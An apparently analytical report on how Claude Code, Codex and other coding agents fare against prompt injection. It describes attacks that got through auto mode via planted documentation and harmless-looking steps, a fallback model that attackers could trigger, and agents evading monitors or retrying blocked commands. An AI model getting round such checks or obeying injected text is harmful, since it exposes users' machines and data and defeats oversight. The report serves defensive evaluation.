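Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the hardened classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The improvement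 on unseen attacks matters most because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the others.

Agents may also find their own way around a monitor. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation a monitor forbids. Without being instructed to, agents got around the monitor in up to 88% of tasks when given three attempts. After a classifier blocks an injected action, an agent may therefore try to reach the same goal another way.

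### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. To support the decision, it commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against indirect prompt injection and published the results in its announcement.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times on every configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data, fraud or stolen credentials. The company used the latest public versions of both products as of July 17, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. It ran each product once with its automated check and once in a mode that lets the agent act freely. The attempt counts below follow from the published percentages:

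| Agent and model | Mode | Attack success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Claude Code with the same models | No permission checks | 0.09% | 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Zero successes with auto mode on is weak evidence that it works, because only two attempts had succeeded across the three models without it. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, a second run would still produce no successes about one time in seven. The test is much more informative about Codex, where 95 fewer attempts succeeded with auto-review on.

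The result shows that these Claude models strongly resisted this set of attacks, even without permission checks. But zero broken scenarios out of 72 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%, even if the 72 were a random sample. Many of the scenarios were not coding tasks. In some, the agent worked in a browser through screenshots, using a simple integration that Trajectory Labs had built for both products. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, so Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model rather than every safeguard a deployment might have.

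The comparison with Codex is further complicated because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the table faced attacks developed on another model. As with the IPI benchmark, the newer Claude models' relation to Opus 4.7 could have helped or hurt them. In Gray Swan's second competition, attacks that had broken a resistant Claude model worked very well on other developers' models, so a high attack success rate against Sol would be expected.

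GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. OpenAI had also released a new version of auto-review the week before Anthropic published, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results. It adds that attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in browser tasks, so 5.83% probably overstates the risk for someone who uses Codex only with text. These caveats probably don't account for the whole gap between the two developers' models, since Opus 5 also resisted attacks far better than Sol on the IPI benchmark, which used different attacks and scenarios.

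Willison welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a possible attack in which a project's instructions list installing a malicious package as a normal step before running the tests, and doubted that any version of auto mode could catch it.

### Two attacks that got through

A month earlier, the AI Now Institute had demonstrated an attack much like the one Willison described. For the institute's report, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov added files to a copy of an open-source library, including documentation that presented a malicious program as part of the project's own security checks. They then asked coding agents to check the library for security problems, and the agents ran the program without asking the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates the report to July 8.

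Khlaaf and Milanov designed the attack for Claude Code, where it worked in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked unchanged on Codex in auto-review with GPT-5.5. When they asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library's code contained prompt injections, neither model found any. But Claude Code had detected and stopped a cruder injection in a real project, where a maintainer told agents to delete his tests and code.

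The demonstration is a proof of concept, so it shows that the attack can succeed in these configurations but not how often. It is relevant to the Trajectory Labs result because both tests used Sonnet 5. The institute used Claude Code versions up to 2.1.199, and Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attacks in version 2.1.205. Unless Anthropic fixed the weakness between those versions, Trajectory Labs' evaluation missed an attack that already worked.

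Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, set out to see how the zero would hold up against a targeted attack. He describes the result in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026). A user asked Claude Code to summarise a website, and the attacker's code ended up running on the user's machine. Crosley gives the counts:

| Version of the attack | Successful runs | 95% Wilson interval |
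|---|---|---|
| Main version | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Second version, one configuration | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Second version, other configuration | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |

Rehberger reports this as a success rate of 60% to 80% and says the sample is small. Five runs are enough to rule out a rate near zero for these attacks, but far too few to tell the versions apart or to tell 60% from 30%.

Willison (2026) points out that in a few runs Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command. The classifier had allowed the actions that led to the attack, then classified the attempt to stop it as dangerous. A false positive can therefore increase the harm from an attack, and counting interrupted tasks would not measure that added harm.

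Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The environment made ordinary actions harmful, as the planted code did in CIPR. A probe for injected instructions has nothing to detect in such cases, and an evaluation limited to indirect prompt injection might not include them.

### How zero and 80% can both be true

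The Trajectory Labs figure is an average over 72 scenarios, whereas Rehberger's describes one attack that he had developed until it worked. If his attack had been a 73rd scenario and had succeeded in seven of ten attempts, Opus 5's attempt-level ASR would have been about 1% and its scenario-level ASR 1.4%. Both figures would still look reassuring, even though an attacker who knew about that scenario could succeed most of the time.

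Real attackers look for a scenario that works and use it repeatedly, rather than picking at random from a list. Rehberger could also develop his attack against Opus 5 in auto mode, while the Trajectory Labs attacks came from work on Opus 4.7. His 60% to 80% success rate doesn't measure how often a typical attack succeeds, because it leaves out any ideas he tried and abandoned.

Layers of defence also tend to fail together. If a model obeyed 1% of injections and a classifier independently missed 17% of the resulting actions, only 0.17% of attacks would succeed. But the two failures aren't independent when an attack consists of steps that look like normal work. Whatever leads the model to treat a program as part of the project's security checks may mislead the classifier too. In Rehberger's case, each action was reasonable by itself, and according to Crosley the harm came from their combination,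 which checking one action at a time is poorly suited to detecting.

Testers could measure this by letting an adaptive attacker attack auto mode directly and telling the attacker whether the probe, the model or the classifier stopped each attempt. The result would be harder to publish in a launch announcement, but the test would be closer to what Rehberger did. To make the result useful, testers would also need to report how often the same settings interrupt legitimate work.

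### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic classified Rehberger's report as "Informative" and did not treat the attack as a vulnerability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that the company said the behaviour was working as designed. According to Crosley's summary of Rehberger's account, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't expect it to catch determined attacks built from harmless-looking steps. For real protection, it points to isolation by the operating system and control of outgoing network traffic.

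Rehberger considers this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0%. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments and warned that the classifier might let some risky actions through. The August announcement also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk. But Anthropic's reply is a better guide to what auto mode can do, because the August announcement puts the 0% directly beneath the claim that auto mode "reduces prompt injection risk", and a reader could easily take the figure as a property of the product.

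Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials out of their reach. These measures limit the damage even when an attack gets past both the model and the classifier. Judgement is still needed, because an agent that has to install packages or read documentation needs some network access. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI responded by restricting which domains its agents could look up.

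Anthropic changed auto mode within a week of Rehberger's post. Claude Code 2.1.257, released on September 1, stopped automatically approving certain attempts to escape containment, such as evading network restrictions, unless the user's environment marks them as expected. It also added a one-time prompt before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Version 2.1.259, released the next day, added an option for unattended machines to deny any action that would otherwise prompt a person. Crosley notes that Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that either version would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

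## What Anthropic's system cards report about coding agents

The 0% in the auto mode announcement came from a single evaluation. Anthropic's system cards allow some comparison over time, because they have included Shade's success rates in coding environments since November 2025. Changes in the attacker and in which model answered the requests explain most of Claude's apparent immunity to injection in February 2026 and its apparent loss of most of that resistance by September.

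### The published series

The table gives the rates with extended thinking on. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario. Rates on opposite sides of a break aren't comparable, even for the same model.

| Card | Model | Attacker | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
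| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Earlier Shade | 0.3% | 10.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Earlier Shade | 0% | 0% | | |
| *Break: retrained attacker* | | | | | | |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Retrained Shade | 2.34% | 24 of 40 | 0.43% | 10 of 40 |
| | Mythos Preview | Retrained Shade | 0% | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0 of 40 |
| | Opus 4.8 | Retrained Shade | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
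| Opus 5, July 2026 | Mythos 5 | Retrained Shade | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | Retrained Shade | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | | |
| | Opus 5 | Retrained Shade | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | |
| *Break: other models may answer* | | | | | | |
| Fable 5.1, Sept 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Retrained Shade | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | Retrained Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
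| | Fable 5 | Retrained Shade | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| | Fable 5.1 | Retrained Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| *Break: stronger attacker* | | | | | | |
| Fable 5.1, Sept 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Stronger Shade | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | Stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| | Fable 5 | Stronger Shade | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
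| | Fable 5.1 | Stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Anthropic didn't state how many scenarios it used in the Opus 4.5 card, but all four of the card's rates for 200 attempts are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 scenarios. Anthropic published separate cards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in June, and the summaries of those cards agree with the table. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and described Sonnet 5 as an improvement on Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting prompt injection.

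### Three rates for Opus 5

In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 had succeeded, breaking 13 of 40 scenarios. Less than six weeks later, in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported a 2.68% success rate for the same model, attacker and scenarios, with 27 scenarios broken. It also reported that a stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40.

The rise to 2.68% probably came from a change in which model answered. Anthropic runs its newer models behind classifiers that look for misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When the cyber classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 can answer in place of the model the user chose, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The September card was the first in which the coding tests included fallbacks. The success rate rose with the share of requests that Opus 4.8 answered:

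| Model requested | Share answered by Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | None | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 57% | 2.68% |
| Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% |
| Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% |

Sonnet 5 serves as a control because it never fell back, and its result was the same in both cards. Fallback to Opus 4.8 could also plausibly account for the size of Opus 5's increase. If every successful attack on Opus 5 had come through Opus 4.8, then Opus 4.8 would have failed in about 4.7% of the attempts it handled, less than the 7.03% Anthropic measured for it in May.

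The effect on Fable 5 was much larger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted organisations. Shade broke Mythos 5 in 8 scenarios in July and Fable 5 in 31 in September. A safeguard against users who ask for help with cyberattacks had handed their sessions to a fallback model that resists injections less well, which left those users more exposed to injections from strangers. Anthropic attributes the gap between the Fable models and the others almost entirely to this fallback, and says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

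The actions requested in a coding test's payloads often look like hacking, which may be why the cyber classifier intervened so often. If so, an attacker who knew about the fallback could write a payload to trigger it and then exploit the weaker model.

Falling back to an older model doesn't always make attacks more successful. The IPI benchmark's replayed attacks succeeded about equally often whether Fable 5.1 or its fallback answered. In the browser test, however, 16% of Fable 5.1's attempts fell back to an older model, and these attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The danger probably depends on how well the attacks suit the older model. Gray Swan had retrained Shade on Opus 4.6 and other models from before Opus 4.8, so its attacks were well suited to the fallback model.

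### The stronger attacker

Gray Swan trained the newest version of Shade for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks, but used the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test a "highly permissive threat model" that doesn't reflect expected attacks. It still considers it useful for stress testing and plans to make it the main coding benchmark in future system cards.

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 90.93% of 8,000 attempts, so about 726 failed. A scenario in which no more than half the attempts succeeded would account for at least 100 of these failures, so there can be at most seven such scenarios. In the other 33 or more, most attempts succeeded.

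This weakens part of Anthropic's case for calling the test permissive, which is that the attacker can optimise against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. At a 90.93% success rate, an attacker rarely needs a second attempt. Even with probes on, 18.21% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. The number of attempts therefore matters much less than it did for the retrained Shade, and the strength of the caveat now depends mostly on whether a real attacker could prepare as thoroughly as the one in the test.

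Fable 5.1's own resistance is hard to judge from its 56.87% attack success rate, because Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in that test. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, which implies that it followed the injection in about 89% of the attempts it handled. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and followed none of the injections.

The absence of successful attacks is good evidence, with some limits. At 200 attempts per scenario, the 2,826 requests must have come from at least 15 scenarios. If they came from a random sample of exactly 15, the result would still be compatible with Shade breaking up to 18% of such scenarios. The classifier also determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, and these may have contained the less harmful payloads. With the earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests directly. These could have come from as few as two scenarios,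 so the lack of successful attacks among them adds little evidence.

The September card has no row for Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview. The fallback results still show Opus 4.8's weakness. Opus 4.6's zero in February had seemed just as reliable as Mythos Preview's zero in May, and nobody outside Anthropic and Gray Swan can tell whether Mythos Preview's result would hold against the stronger attacker.

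Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, the company writes that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The safety summary in the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model simply as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. That wording suggests a general gain, although the card's wording allows for tests in which the model only matched Opus 5. Matching Opus 5 would be a low standard on the new coding test, where the attacker succeeded against that model in every scenario.

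### How the labels changed

In May, Anthropic labelled the two rates for Opus 4.8 "1 attempt" and "200 attempts". By July, it had changed the labels for the same results to "Attempts" and "Scenarios".

A programmer is likely to read the May headings as describing one attacker and one target. On that reading, "1 attempt" is the chance that the first malicious file fools the agent, and "200 attempts" is the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through. Both interpretations assume that the programmer's own project resembles an average scenario. But all of Shade's successes fell in 23 of the 40 scenarios, so the average may not describe any actual scenario.

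The July headings emphasize what the testers counted. The fraction 23/40 also shows how small the sample is, which the 57.5% in the May card does not. But the July headings leave out the number of attempts, so someone who copies 23/40 without the caption may take it as a fixed property of the model.

Anthropic used both conventions in the Opus 4.8 card. The coding and computer-use tables had columns for 1 and 200 attempts, while the browser table gave the percentage of scenarios first and then the percentage of attempts. The first column therefore showed 7.03% of attempts for coding but 62.8% of scenarios for the browser. The browser figure comparable to the 7.03% was 31.5% of attempts.

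The coding table in the Opus 4.5 card had no safeguards column, although the computer-use table did. The coding table in the Opus 4.8 card had one, and the Fable 5.1 card labels it "PI probes" (prompt injection probes) instead of "safeguards". The newer label is more informative because Claude Code has other protections that the coding test leaves out.

### What readers took from the tables

Press accounts of these figures can easily leave out the test conditions. VentureBeat wrote of Opus 4.6 that an injection in a constrained coding environment fails every time, with a "0% success rate across 200 attempts, no safeguards needed". Shade had 200 attempts in each scenario, so the quote understates the size of the test by suggesting 200 in total. The claim that no safeguards are needed overstates the result, because the test showed only that one attacker, which Anthropic has since replaced,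 had failed.

A summary of the Mythos 5 card by Digital Applied (2026) compares a 0.41% success rate for attacks on Mythos 5 in coding with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, a ratio of about one to five. Its list of headline figures doesn't mention that both rates were measured with safeguards on. With safeguards off, the rates were 0.45% and 7.03%, a ratio of about one to sixteen. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second compares the models without their safeguards.

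Neither would have helped a team that used Fable 5 under the conditions of the September test. With probes on and fallbacks included, 2.42% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. One would expect the rates to be similar, because Opus 4.8 answers 99% of the requests.

Anthropic also simplifies the results in its own summaries. In the summary of the Opus 4.8 card, it says that the model resists injections less well than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but that applying safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". This is true in the browser test, where Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 with safeguards. In coding, however, the attack success rate with safeguards was 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.43% for Opus 4.7, and in computer use it was 5.11% and 0.61%. Anthropic calls the coding result "a slight regression" in the section on coding, though the rate is almost five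 times as high.

Anthropic defends the regression as a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. That could be right, but the card's section on prompt injection gives no false positive rate for either model, so readers can't check the claim from that section.

The only prompt injection result in the summary of the Fable 5.1 card is that the model is Anthropic's most resistant to date on the IPI benchmark. The attack success rate was 1.0% within 15 attempts, and 0.3% in the coding scenarios. The summary omits that Shade succeeded against the model in 38 of 40 coding scenarios, and that Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of Shade. Anthropic includes the full tables in the body of the card and discusses the poor results openly there.

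### Caveats and a correction

Anthropic has disclosed most of the facts that make the series hard to interpret, including the change of attacker in May and the models used to train the new attacker. In September it answered a question the earlier cards had left open, explaining that Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it "unchanged" against the latest ones.

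The attacker is familiar with the scenarios, which raises the attack success rate, but it was not trained on the newest models, which lowers the rate. Anthropic's caveat that the threat model is permissive covers only the first effect. Anthropic also describes the coding and computer-use tests as measuring resistance to attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model. In the coding test, most of that refinement apparently happened while the attacker was being trained against other models.

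Anthropic doesn't list the models used to train the stronger attacker. The gap between Sonnet 5's 19.47% and Opus 5's 90.93% could therefore reflect a real difference in resistance, or the attacker may have learned on models that share more weaknesses with Opus 5. The fallback also complicates comparisons between rows because it affects only some of the models. Anthropic doesn't give the fallback's share for Opus 5 in this test, but it confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

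The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how much to think. Anthropic's interface had changed to turn thinking on by default when a tester left the setting out. The error affects the rates of 0.39% and 0.43% that the Opus 5 card gave for computer use without thinking. With thinking actually off, Anthropic now reports 3.57% for Opus 5 in computer use, compared with 0.18% with thinking on. Fallbacks also changed between the two cards, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

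In coding, extended thinking did not consistently lower the corrected attack success rates. Against the stronger attacker, 40.30% of attempts on Sonnet 5 succeeded without thinking and 19.47% with it. On Opus 5, 84.94% succeeded without thinking and 90.93% with it. A team can't assume that extended thinking will protect its agent, although it clearly helped the models in the May card.

### What the cards leave out

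The coding sections of the Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 cards contain no scenario texts or example payloads. They also don't state the attacker's goals or how the testers judged whether an attempt succeeded, so readers can't tell how difficult those goals were.

The cards give no confidence intervals for these rates, and readers can calculate only some of them. For Fable 5.1, which had 38 broken scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of scenarios broken runs from 83% to 99%. An interval for the 56.87% rate would require the number of successful attacks in each scenario, which the cards don't give. Without those numbers, it is also hard to judge Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1, at 12.80%, had the lowest rate of any model with probes on. Sonnet 5 had 15.76%, and a few scenarios could account for the difference.

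Anthropic also doesn't report how much the attack cost to prepare. The 200 attempts cover only the last stage, after Gray Swan had trained the attacker. Whether a criminal could afford that preparation depends on how much computing power and expert time it took. If it cost a few thousand dollars, the new results would be a warning about attacks in the near future. If it cost millions, only a few attackers could repeat it, though anyone who obtained the finished payloads could reuse them.

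The tables also omit task completion, so they don't show whether a model resisted attacks while still doing its work. The coding sections don't name the harness, whereas the Fable 5.1 card says its browser test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. The browser test also included auto mode, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on in 110 scenarios. The coding table includes only the probes, not auto mode, although auto mode has been the default in Claude Code since August. The coding test therefore has no published rate for the configuration that most new Claude Code users will run.

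### Reasons to withhold and reasons to check

Anthropic hasn't given specific reasons for leaving these details out of its coding results, but it has explained its approach to disclosure elsewhere. The Opus 4.8 card reproduces Anthropic's request for Claude Mythos Preview to review the alignment section. In that request, Anthropic wrote that it didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing its models, or publish claims it couldn't support. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives less detail about several incidents than it otherwise would, to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems and because those organisations asked not to be named.

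The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the payloads. The newest ones work about nine times in ten against Opus 5 without probes, so publishing them would give attackers a working tool. Whether to publish the scenario texts is harder to decide. Attackers could rehearse on them, and developers could train on them, which would make the test measure memory rather than resistance. But without the texts, a team can't tell whether its own repository resembles any of the 40 scenarios.

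These reasons don't apply to most of the other omissions. Anthropic could number the scenarios and publish the successes in each one without revealing what happens in them. Readers could then calculate proper margins of error and see which weaknesses two models share. An attacker would also gain little from the scoring rule, the list of models behind the stronger attacker, the fallback share for each row or the completion rate for legitimate tasks. Some of these details might help a competitor, but Anthropic already publishes similar information about other tests, including the fallback shares for the earlier attacker.

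The error in the thinking setting shows why outside checks matter. The wrong labels stayed in the Opus 5 card for more than five weeks, and Gray Swan, which had run the tests, found the mistake. Readers could not have found it from the published percentages. Gray Swan has an interest in accurate measurements, but it also sells the attacker and works for Anthropic, so an evaluator with no stake in the result would also be useful.

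As its models become more capable, Anthropic now requires external evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers switched on. This makes the results more realistic for customers, who also get the fallbacks, and without it the fallback problem in coding might have gone unnoticed. But the results can then mostly reflect a different model from the one being tested. In the run with the earlier attacker, only about one request in twenty reached Fable 5.1, so the reported rate almost entirely measured a model released in May.

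Anthropic could give a few evaluators access to both configurations under a confidentiality agreement, along with the scenarios and complete logs. It could also publish old payloads once they no longer work on any model it still offers. For now, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of the test, and they have some reason to. The company replaced attackers that made its models look good, including the one from February, and reported that the new attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in every scenario. It also published a correction that raised some of its own rates.

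### One row in plain words

In the last row of the series, which covers Fable 5.1 against the stronger attacker, the rates fall from 56.87% to 12.80% and from 38 of 40 to 36 of 40 when probes are added.

Gray Swan had already trained an attacker on 40 coding situations, and let it make 200 attempts in each. The target was the service that handles customer requests for Fable 5.1 with thinking on, which in most cases meant Opus 4.8. Without probes, the attacker succeeded in about 4,550 of 8,000 attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 situations. With probes, it succeeded in about 1,020 attempts, and at least once in 36 situations.

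A well-prepared attacker was able to break this service in nearly every situation tested. Probes cut each attempt's chance of success by more than three quarters, but they made few situations safe. That is reason enough not to rely on the model and its probes alone when strangers can write to a repository and the agent holds an access token. The row doesn't measure how likely an ordinary malicious GitHub issue is to succeed, because few of the people who write those have trained an attacker on the target's situation. It also isn't evidence that Fable 5.1 itself obeys injections, since every success came through the older model. The result doesn't apply to Claude Code in auto mode, where a classifier would also have checked the agent's actions.

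## What other developers report and whether the figures can be compared

A team choosing between Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI has to compare Anthropic's figures with those of developers that use different attackers, test different surfaces and count results differently. Directly comparing OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's can rank the models in the wrong order, even though OpenAI now publishes enough numbers to attempt it.

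### OpenAI's connector score

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a single prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The model scored 0.963, where higher is better, on known attacks against connectors, which let a model read outside services such as email. The attacks place instructions in what a tool returns. The section on prompt injection doesn't give the number of attacks or the number of attempts at each, and the test doesn't cover coding. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 with two coding models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, on accidental damage to a user's files, but the injection table includes neither.

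GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998, so the failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI didn't comment on the increase in that section. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 again, this time at 1.000:

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
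| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

OpenAI notes that comparison values come from recent snapshots of older models and may vary slightly, so a newer snapshot could explain the change for GPT-5.5. Unless OpenAI copied the older models' scores, a change in the attacks or the scoring is less likely, because all three of those scores stayed the same to the third decimal. The 0.963 that circulated in the spring was therefore accurate, but OpenAI has since replaced it.

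The search and function-calling scores come from stronger attacks, in largely the same format, on web search and calls to other tools. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.2% of the connector attacks and 30.3% of the stronger ones. The two tests also involve different tools, so attack strength may not explain the whole gap, but the near-perfect connector score was clearly a poor guide to how the model would handle harder attacks.

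OpenAI dropped both tests in September. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), recent models have saturated them. That is clearly true of the connector test, but the GPT-5.6 models still failed on 5% to 10% of the stronger attacks in July. OpenAI gives no Astra score for either test in the main section on prompt injection, so readers can't compare Astra with earlier models on these tests.

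Readers can also be misled when two versions of a model share a name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate card for ChatGPT's August update, reports 1.000 on connectors for GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex was still running the July version of Sol, so a programmer who looked up the newest card would have found the result for a model that Codex didn't use.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI added a harder test to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3. It uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning together with a group of defending models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. Each training environment specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a local file, the body of an email or the output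 of a tool.

In the evaluation, OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defending model to get a success rate per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports indirect injection rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

In the Astra card, OpenAI presents the same measurement the other way round, as a defender success rate that rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%, although the success rate rose by less than four percentage points.

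Part of that drop may be specific to GPT-Red. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra, then measured both models with GPT-Red. OpenAI tested in environments kept out of the attacker's training, which shows that the resistance carries over to new situations but can't show whether it carries over to a different attacker.

The Astra card contains a partial check on this. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026 against Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. If all scenarios were equally hard, this implies a 0.59% success rate per attempt. If some were harder than others, the average would have to be higher. Single attempts from Gray Swan's collection therefore succeeded at least 2.8 times as often as GPT-Red's 0.21%. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ.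 But GPT-Red revises its attacks, and OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, so a fixed collection like Gray Swan's would be unlikely to do better against Astra unless Astra had become used to GPT-Red in particular.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker against models that haven't trained on it. OpenAI recreated the competition setting from Dziemian and colleagues and had both people and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each side had, and a difference in attempts could account for much of the gap.

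### What OpenAI reports about coding

OpenAI has also used GPT-Red against Codex. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and faced ten scenarios in which the attacker tried to steal data. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 prompted to act as an attacker, but it doesn't give either success rate in its text. OpenAI also says that its latest model scores above 97% on several injection benchmarks for developer tools and browsing, but it doesn't describe the attacks.

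Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks include coding scenarios, but OpenAI pools the coding results with those for computer use and tool use. The bounty results for Sonnet 4.6 showed that a pooled rate can be much lower than the rate in coding.

Some relevant results are in the card's alignment section. In one test, Sol was given a browsing task during which it could open a simulated message board, where posts told it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. These posts fit the definition of prompt injection, although OpenAI classes the test as one of unintended communication between agents. Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52% of runs and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol, a later model in Astra's family, did so in 11%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate everyday risk. It does show that Sol, despite its 3.77% result against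 GPT-Red, could be misled by text about half the time in another setting.

Another test measures whether models try to get around auto-review, which checks Codex's riskier commands. After auto-review refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. The test involved no attacker, but it matters for injection because an agent may retry a blocked action in another form. In an appendix added on September 22, OpenAI reported a rate of 7.3% for Sol on a slightly updated version of the test, so small revisions to a test, or chance, can evidently change a model's rate by almost half.

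### When 0.963 equals 3.7%

Subtracting 0.963 from 1 gives 0.037, so a robustness score of 0.963 looks equivalent to an attack success rate of 3.7%. Three published figures happen to fall near that value:

| Model | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 0.963 | Resistance to a fixed set of known attacks on connectors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | Successful attempts by GPT-Red, which adapts |
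| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | Successful attacks in a browser, with safeguards off |

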